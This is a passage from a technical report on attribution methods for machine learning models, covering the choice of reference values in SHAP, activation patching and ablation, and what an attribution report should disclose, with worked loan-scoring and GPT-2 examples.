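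The analyst also has to decide how much of the answer to explain at once. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* averages scores over the generated tokens. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces individual tokens, since users often want the source of one number, year or name. It reports 11–23% better accuracy than earlier methods at this task.

The input also has to be divided into features. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, consider single words too restrictive as features because their meaning depends so much on context. They describe HEDGE, a method that starts with the whole text and splits it where the parts interact least. It first divides "Sorry! I wish that went better" into "Sorry!" and the rest, then splits the rest further, scoring the parts at every level. For a long document, whole passages are often more useful features,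 since removing one leaves the other sentences intact.

### One name changed

Researchers also ask which parts of a model produced an output. The main parts are attention heads, which copy information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position. A part's activation is the set of numbers it produces for a given input. To measure a part's role, we have to replace its activation with another one.

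Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. As *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, researchers run one prompt and save its activations, run the other normally, then rerun it with one saved activation inserted. They repeat this across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

The second prompt is the sentence about the store with the second "John" changed to "Mary". A hypothetical model has two components. One adds 5 to the logit of every name when the grammar indicates that a name comes next. The other adds 3 to the logit of whichever name appears only once. The original prompt gives Mary a logit of 8 and John a logit of 5, and the second prompt reverses these values. The table shows how far the output falls when we replace each component's activation during the original prompt.

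| Replacement | Output | Grammar component | Name component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Mary's logit | 5 | 3 |
| Zero | Mary's logit minus John's | 0 | 3 |
| Second prompt | Mary's logit | 0 | 3 |
| Second prompt | Mary's logit minus John's | 0 | 6 |

With activations from the second prompt, the grammar component gets no credit, because both prompts call for a name and its activation is the same in both. The comparison isolates the choice between Mary and John, but it doesn't show that the grammar component is unnecessary. Setting it to zero would lower Mary's logit from 8 to 3, and an ordinary word such as "the" might then have the highest logit.

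Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. They list several ways to change the names, which trace different things. Here are four applied to this sentence:

| First two names | Who gives the drink | Expected answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Mary | John | Which name is repeated |
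| Alice and John | John | Alice | The identity of the answer |
| John and Mary | John | Mary | The order of the names |
| Mary and John | Alice | No single answer | Whether any name is repeated |

The choice of replacement affects which components researchers find. GPT-2 small has three "name mover" heads that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, changed only the second mention of the repeated name, they detected at most one of the three. When they changed the two names at the start instead, almost every version of activation patching found all three.

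The direction of copying matters too. Suppose the output needs two components that work side by side, like $\min(x_1, x_2)$ in the earlier sections. Copying one altered activation into the original run breaks the output, so each component looks essential, but copying one original activation into the altered run doesn't restore it, so each looks irrelevant. The Shapley value would average the two results. The pattern reverses when either component alone is enough, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the direction with this in mind.

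### Noise and fitted constants

An older way to create the second prompt was to add random noise to the embeddings of key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with substituting a similar word, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and restored the original activations of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as evidence of where the model recalls facts. The peak was between a fifth and a half as high when words were substituted instead.

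They then examined GPT-2 small's attention heads as it processed 500 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The name mover heads normally gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After substitution, they showed the same pattern with the names swapped, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name recovered the whole gap between the names' logits after substitution (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution wherever a suitable word exists. On some arithmetic tasks, substitution rather than noise gave the sharper peaks.

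Many questions have no natural second prompt to supply a replacement activation, so researchers often use zero or an average. Wang and colleagues call zero arbitrary because later components may rely on an activation's usual level. They averaged activations over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated but keeps the grammar.

An activation's usual level can account for most of the error caused by replacing it with zero. Suppose a component outputs 9 for one answer and 11 for the other, equally often, and the rest of the model passes the number on. Replacing the output with zero gives an average squared error of $(81 + 121)/2 = 101$. Replacing it with the mean, 10, gives an error of 1, so only 1 of the 101 comes from losing the information about the answer, and the other 100 comes from removing the usual level. Replacing it with its value on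 a random prompt gives an error of 2, because that value is right half of the time and off by 2 otherwise.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call that unavoidable part "deletion". They call the rest "spoofing", because the replacement misleads the later components. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x; a),\, f(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

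Here $f(x; a)$ is the output with the component's activation set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the normal output. If a replacement is drawn independently of $x$, its loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't do better than the best constant.

On the name task, the loss with optimal ablation for the median component of GPT-2 small was 11% of the loss with zero ablation, 18% of the loss with random activations and 33% of the loss with the mean. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of these by definition, so a better argument for it is that its ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from paired prompts, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. It also distinguished more clearly between important and unimportant layers for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When optimal ablation had removed the subject, restoring attention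 layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered up to 43% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20% when noise had removed it. Layers that seemed unimportant recovered about 2%, compared with 7% with noise.

The best constant still depends on the prompts used to fit it. If Mary were the answer in 90% of them, the best constant for the name component would favour Mary, and the component would seem nearly irrelevant on prompts where she was the answer. Being male scored low in the hiring example for the same reason.

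### Replacement values in recent work

Researchers have not settled on a standard replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary choice but uses it in its main experiments, then repeats them with averages. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) also uses zero and leaves averages to later work.

In some models, it hardly matters whether a removed activation is replaced with zero or with its mean. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed units from seven language models and compared the loss of accuracy under the two methods. In five models, the losses had a correlation of at least 0.988, because average activations in those models are almost zero. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. Most of the well-known experiments on replacement values used GPT-2, so the choice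 may matter less in other models than those experiments suggest.

The effect also depends on how much of the model one replaces. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and identified the circuit, or set of components, behind each prediction.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Activation from another input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the circuit: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
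| Replace everything else: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Many components make the predicted token less likely, and setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes their effect too, which makes the circuit look more capable than it is. Oskin calls zero the least informative choice for this test, but the paper's main result, that eight components are enough to produce a prediction, also comes from setting everything else at that position to zero. Eight random components never produced the prediction, so the result is still meaningful, but a test that used averages instead of zeros would be more convincing.

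Activations from a second prompt are ones the model actually produced, but it may never produce them in combination with the first prompt's other activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push a model's internal state outside its normal range. Marginal fill-in has the same weakness, because giving one applicant another's debt can combine values that don't occur together.

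Changing the contrast prompts can also change the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) varied these prompts while keeping the target prompts fixed. For toxic text, switching to ordinary web pages produced a circuit whose connections had an overlap of only 0.07 with the original's, where 1 means identical, though steering the model with either circuit had similar effects. For sycophancy, the method failed when the contrast prompts weren't multiple-choice questions like the targets. A format shared by both sets gets no credit, like the grammar in the Mary and John pair, but a format found in only one set can obscure the behaviour of interest.

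A circuit found on one pair of inputs may not carry over to another. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit found on one pair of sentences about verb agreement shifted the output on a second pair by 0.22 in the wrong direction. The second pair's own circuit shifted it by 0.07 in the right direction. The benchmark in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) fixes one alternative input for each example, which makes competing methods comparable, but their results depend on those alternatives.

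In attribution graphs, a newer approach, the replacement is implicit. *Circuit Tracing*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, trains a more readable substitute for a model's feed-forward layers. The substitute consists of features that are mostly off, and the graph shows how the active ones influence each other and the output. The software *circuit-tracer* computes these direct effects only for features that are not zero, so the implicit comparison is with each feature switched off, as in gradient × input. Zero is a more natural reference here than for an attention head, because features are usually off. But a feature that is off for this prompt receives no attribution, even if the answer depended on its being off.

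The original graphs also hold attention fixed at its values for the prompt. In the sentence about the store, the name mover heads produce "Mary" by attending to her name, so such a graph could trace "Mary" from the prompt to the output without explaining why the model predicted it over "John". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap by adding explanations of attention to the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) still used graphs with fixed attention but let attention change when it tested them by swapping features. It suggests that this mismatch may have caused some of its failures.

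## What should a report of attributions disclose?

Scores depend on the reference sample in SHAP, the baseline in integrated gradients and the second prompt in activation patching, but a bar chart of the scores doesn't show which reference the analyst used. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on a baseline a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones.

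Two proposals from 2026 list what a report should state. In July, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist that authors and reviewers can use for research papers. Pliatsika proposes the Shapley Card, a short form that accompanies the explanation, like the "model cards" that some developers publish with their models. Neither is an adopted standard, and Pliatsika calls the card a starting point.

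### A checklist and a card

| What the reader learns | Checklist | Shapley Card |
|---|---|---|
| Why someone made the explanation | No item of its own | Intended context |
| Which case it explains | Item 1 | Explicand (the input) |
| The model | Item 1, with its design and training data | Model, with its inputs |
| The output scored | Item 1 | Target, with its units |
| What counts as a feature | Item 2, with any changes made for display | Attributes |
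| The reference | Item 3, with the number of samples | Reference |
| The fill-in rule | Item 4 | Assumptions |
| The path, or how the software samples groups of features | Item 5 | Other |
| Which mathematical conditions the scores meet | Item 6 | None |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Item 7 | Other |
| Results of tests on the method | Items 8 and 9 | None |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Item 10 | None |

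The card covers only Shapley values, while the checklist also covers gradient and masking methods. The card has an entry for the explanation's purpose, which the checklist lacks. Sarpong and Commey want readers to be able to decide whether an attribution suits the user's question, but readers can't do that if nobody has written the question down.

The checklist's extra items are mostly about whether the method works. For item 8, researchers scramble the model's weights, or the labels it trains on, and check that the scores change. For item 9, they report at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Readers can use these results to spot broken software, but can't learn from them which comparison the software made. A deletion or insertion score under item 9 is also hard to interpret unless researchers report the replacement values used in the test.

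Both papers include filled-in examples, but even these are incomplete. The checklist's first example is a credit model explained with TreeSHAP and 1,000 references from the training data. Under item 7 it reports "no sampling error". That is true of TreeSHAP's calculation for those 1,000 references, but another 1,000 would give slightly different scores. If a feature's single-reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval is about ±0.006. The example also omits the model's average output for the references and the reason for choosing them. The second example explains an image classifier with a blurred baseline. It gives an insertion score of 0.74 but omits the model's output for the blurred image and what filled the missing pixels in the insertion test.

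Pliatsika fills in two cards for the survival-show contestant whose agent asked why she didn't get a "maybe". Both cards list the context as "Local", meaning the explanation covers a single prediction. If they listed the agent's question instead, a reader could see that the card that uses the whole population as its reference answers a different question.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* also says researchers should stop reporting a single run as if it were the explanation. It recommends repeating the whole process several times, including training the model, then summarising how much the feature rankings vary and comparing that variation with the variation between randomly generated explanations. On the study's smaller data sets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the references did, and on the larger ones redrawing changed them more.

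Whether to report the effect of retraining depends on the claim. If one trained model refused an applicant, the results of another training run don't help explain that refusal. A claim in a medical paper that a blood value is important for predicting a disease is broader, and should still hold after the model is retrained.

### The minimum

Readers need enough information to recompute the attribution scores and to know what question they answer. Pliatsika phrases the question behind any set of Shapley values roughly as follows: how did these features bring this case to this outcome, relative to the outcome we would expect for these references? Any report should name the model, the case and the method. Eight more facts are enough to complete the question and repeat the calculation.

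| What to state | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The output scored and its scale | A score in log-odds is a change in probability |
| The reference population and why it was chosen | The scores describe the case on its own, or compare it with the group the reader has in mind |
| The fill-in rule | The model uses every feature that has a nonzero score |
| The sample size and how the sample was drawn | Running the software again would give the same scores |
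| The average output for the references | The scores add up to the model's output |
| The spread across references and the uncertainty of the mean | A feature with a small average score hardly mattered, or a narrow lead is a real one |
| How features were grouped and coded | A low score for an age range means that age hardly mattered |
| The scores under one other defensible reference | The signs and the ranking hold for any comparison |

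A report should state the scale of its attributions, which is easy to forget. In Watson's loan example, Ruth's age scored −0.168 in log-odds. Someone who read that as a change in probability would think her age had lowered her probability by 17 percentage points. At her predicted probability of 0.73, the reduction is about 3 percentage points.

Knowing which output the scores explain matters even to people who built the model. Pliatsika looked at contestants in the survival-show data who should have got a "maybe" but got a "no" from the network. With "maybe or not" as the output, their attribution scores were almost identical to those of similar people who rightly got a "no". Compared with similar people who rightly got a "maybe", the main difference was in the score for height. That suggested the network had put the height limit in the wrong place. Changing only the heights and running the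 network again confirmed this, showing that the limit was about 50.3 instead of 50. With the plain result as the output, the scores for muscle mass varied more, although these people all had nearly the same muscle mass. An engineer who didn't know which output the scores explained could have spent time looking for the error there.

A report should say why the analyst chose the reference, when they chose it, and which other references they tried and dropped. It should also give the sample size, because Yuan and colleagues, among others, found that redrawing the sample can change the order of the features. If the software compressed the sample, the report should say so.

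The second reference should be one that another sensible reader would ask for. Replacing last year's applicants with this year's would usually change the scores very little, so it would be a weak test. For a refused loan, the two comparison groups in the commentary on Regulation B are an obvious pair. One sentence is enough to report that the two sets of scores agree, but if a feature's score changes sign, that may be the most useful finding in the report.

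These facts also help when two explanations conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before treating such a conflict as a real disagreement, they would check that:

1. both explanations score the same output and use the same features
2. the fill-in rules and baselines match
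3. neither result is far from what a longer calculation gives

With two full disclosures, the first two checks take a few minutes of reading.

### The same age in years and in ranges

A report should disclose how features were coded, because the coding can change the scores as much as the reference does. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used census data on incomes in Virginia. They kept a model and its SHAP explainer fixed and changed only how they recorded age. For one person, age had the largest score of any feature when recorded in years, but it dropped to fifth place when the researchers sorted ages into twelve ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its range. In some of their other tests, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in a single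 category could bring the score for race close to zero.

For example, suppose a model's output rises by 1 for every year of age. The person is 30, and the four references are 40, 40, 40 and 60, with an average of 45, so age scores −15. If everyone under 50 is instead recorded as 40 and everyone else as 60, the person counts as 40 and the references still average 45, so the score shrinks in magnitude to −5. Three of the four references now have the same recorded age as the person, so comparisons with them contribute nothing to the score.

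Ranges are acceptable, and some readers may find them clearer. But a report should list them, because readers can infer little about the effect of someone's exact age from a low score for age in wide ranges. An auditor looking into age discrimination should also ask for scores based on age in years, because Hwang and colleagues show that a company could use ranges to make age look less important.

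Categories cause a related problem when software stores them as several yes-or-no columns. Hwang and colleagues describe a non-smoker who gets one score because "smoker: no" is true and another because "smoker: yes" is false. A reader who notices only one score will underestimate the role of smoking. Their remedy is to add up the scores of all of a feature's columns. Pliatsika's grouping instead treats the columns as one feature from the start.

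Adding up the scores of related columns can give a different total from treating those columns as one feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the columns show that an applicant rents, does not own a home and has a low income, and 0 otherwise. The reference is a homeowner with a high income. With three separate features, the output changes only when the last of them is switched from the reference's value to the applicant's, so each scores 1/3 and the two housing columns add up to 2/3. With housing as one feature, housing and income score 1/2 each. A report that gives a total for housing therefore has to state which method it used.

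### A statement for a refused applicant

Here is a full disclosure for the loan model used throughout this report, with invented details. The applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 20, and scored 40 but needed a score of 60.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model and method | Score = 2 × income − 3 × debt, both in thousands of dollars. Shapley values for one refused applicant. |
| Output and scale | The credit score in points, before comparison with the pass mark of 60. This applicant scored 40. |
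| Reference and reason | The 12,000 people who applied last year and scored exactly 60. We chose this group before computing any attributions, because the applicant needs to know why they fell short of approval. |
| Fill-in rule | Marginal. When we withhold income or debt, we take its value from a member of the reference sample, whatever the applicant's other value is. |
| Sample | 400 of the 12,000, drawn at random. We keep the list of records and the random seed on file. |
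| Reference output | 60 for every member of the sample |
| Attributions | Income −8, debt −12. They add up to −20, which is 40 minus 60. |
| Uncertainty | ±0.9 for each attribution, at 95% confidence, from the draw of the sample |
| Spread | In the middle half of single comparisons, income scored between −14 and −2, and debt between −18 and −6. Income lowered the score in 84% of comparisons. |
| Features | Income is yearly pay before tax. Debt is everything owed except a mortgage. Both are exact amounts, not ranges. |
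| Another reference | Against 10,000 applicants drawn at random from everyone who applied, with an average score of 50: income +20, debt −30, each within ±1 |

A reader can check both sets of attributions without the software, because 60 − 8 − 12 and 50 + 20 − 30 both equal 40. Arithmetic isn't enough to check the reference sample, which can mislead an audit if it is drawn selectively, so the auditor should control how the sample is drawn.

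The applicant needs much less. Two sentences would do:

> We compared you with people who only just qualified. On average they earned \$54,000 and owed \$16,000, while you earn \$50,000 and owe \$20,000. Your higher debt lowered your score by more points than your lower income did. Your income is above the average for all applicants, so it counted against you only because we compared you with people who only just qualified.

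The statement "income lowered your score" doesn't name a reference, and it is true of the first comparison but not the second. The applicant would probably conclude that they earn less than most applicants, when they earn \$10,000 more than average. They might also decide to look for a better-paid job, although debt was the larger factor in both comparisons.

The two-sentence version prevents those mistakes, but it leaves out what would have been enough. With the same debt, an income of \$54,000 gives a score of only 48, though an applicant might think it would have secured the loan. To reach 60 with a single change, the applicant would need an income of \$60,000 or a debt of about \$13,300. Those figures come from running the model with other values, and a lender that wants to give advice should add them in a separate sentence.

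### What papers report now

Published research usually seems to state much less than this. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve.

Medical papers are a better guide to everyday use, because their authors mostly apply existing software. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, reviewed 76 papers, of which 63 used SHAP and eight used LIME. Only one of the papers that used either method reported the settings its authors had chosen by judgement. This is close to a count of papers that state their reference, but the review doesn't list which settings it looked for.

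The reference is easy to leave out, as Caterson and colleagues do in their review when they write that the SHAP values for a prediction add up to the prediction itself. The values add up to the prediction minus the average output for the references. A clinician who added them up would find that the total didn't match the prediction, and might blame the software.

Some papers leave out even the method, so a reader has no way to guess the reference. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, looked at 62 models too complex to interpret directly. For 15 of them, the published study did not specify how its authors had produced the explanation.

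*CLE-SH* (Kim, Lee and Seo, 2024) reviews 33 biomedical papers published in one week of April 2024. Of these, 28 included SHAP's summary plot, which draws a dot for each patient's score on each of the leading features. Only one paper applied statistics to its SHAP values, and it did so for an analysis other than checking whether the scores were reliable. Among the papers whose plots left out some features, 15% used a formal selection method. Most showed a number of features such as 10, 15 or 20 without giving a reason.

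Twenty was also the most common number in *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review in which 21 of the 22 studies that used explanation methods chose SHAP. A plot that leaves out features should state their combined score. Without it, readers can't check the total or tell whether many small contributions outweigh the few large ones shown.

None of these reviews counted how many papers state a reference population. The share is probably low, given how few papers report any settings at all. A future review could measure it by also recording whether each paper states its reference population.

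### Do lay readers understand a reference?

There is even less evidence about how readers interpret a reference once a report states it. *How does the model make predictions?* (2023), a review of machine learning in healthcare, estimates that patients could understand only 16% of the explanation methods that papers reported. The reviewers did not test this with patients, and their estimate covers whole methods, not the reference in particular.

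The studies with professionals don't fill this gap. The German cardiovascular staff mostly preferred SHAP, but people can like an explanation without knowing what it compares the input with. The clarity ratings that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected don't show whether anyone could say what a score was measured against.

The people who propose better reporting have mostly left this problem to others. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* lists how to explain variable scores to non-experts as future work. Pliatsika asks other researchers to design versions of the card for readers with different levels of technical knowledge. Most loan applicants would not understand the card's current entries, such as "Assume: Independence".

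Researchers could test the two wordings by showing one group the sentence "income lowered your score" and another group the two-sentence version above, then asking both whether the applicant earned more or less than the average applicant, and whether earning \$54,000 would have been enough. The second group should do better on the first question, because its version contains the answer. The second question is harder, and poor results on it would be a good reason to print the model's answer alongside the attributions.

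### Too much to read, or one default for everyone

One objection is that disclosing all this overloads readers. Pliatsika replies that the complexity already exists, and that hiding the choices only makes the scores look more objective than they are. This is a good answer for auditors and researchers, but an applicant can still receive an accurate form that is too long to use. The lender therefore needs a short version in the letter and a full version available on request.

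The full version is also less work than it looks. In the loan statement, the rows on the reference, the fill-in rule, the sample and the features are the same for every refused applicant, so the lender writes them once. Only the applicant's details and results change, and software can fill those in. Sarpong and Commey's credit example covers all ten items in about a hundred words, which take far less effort to read than a summary plot with 20 features and hundreds of coloured dots.

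A second objection is that everyone could use the same default, which would make disclosure unnecessary. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) contains an example that shows how much would depend on the default. Its model adds up four features, and the input is (1, 2, 3, 4). With an all-zero baseline, the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The toolkit's developers then used a reference sample of 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and got very different scores. Each feature's reference value averages about 5, so the expected scores are:

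| Reference | First feature | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Uniform between 0 and 10 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −10 |

Every attribution changes sign, and the ranking by size reverses. Either reference could reasonably be a program's default, and a reader who saw only one row would not know about the other.

The developers say that the zero baseline matches intuition here because a sum of nothing is zero. To make an informed choice of baseline, the lender needs to know whom the applicant should be compared with, which depends on what the explanation is for. It doesn't need to know what an applicant without an income would be like, so the developers are too pessimistic when they add that an informed choice is impossible unless someone knows exactly what leaving a feature out would do.

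Experts don't agree on a default either. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image, while Cui and Fan recommend the all-zero image for explaining a whole photograph. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal fill-in as the default, with conditional fill-in as a supplement when features are meaningfully related. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to know how a model uses its inputs, but they still have to choose a reference population.

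Even if the field agreed on a default reference, a report would still need to say that it was used. Readers can't see the software's settings, and some will have another comparison in mind, like the nurse who wanted the normal range for each blood value. A shared default would only shorten the disclosure to a phrase such as "compared with the average of the training data".
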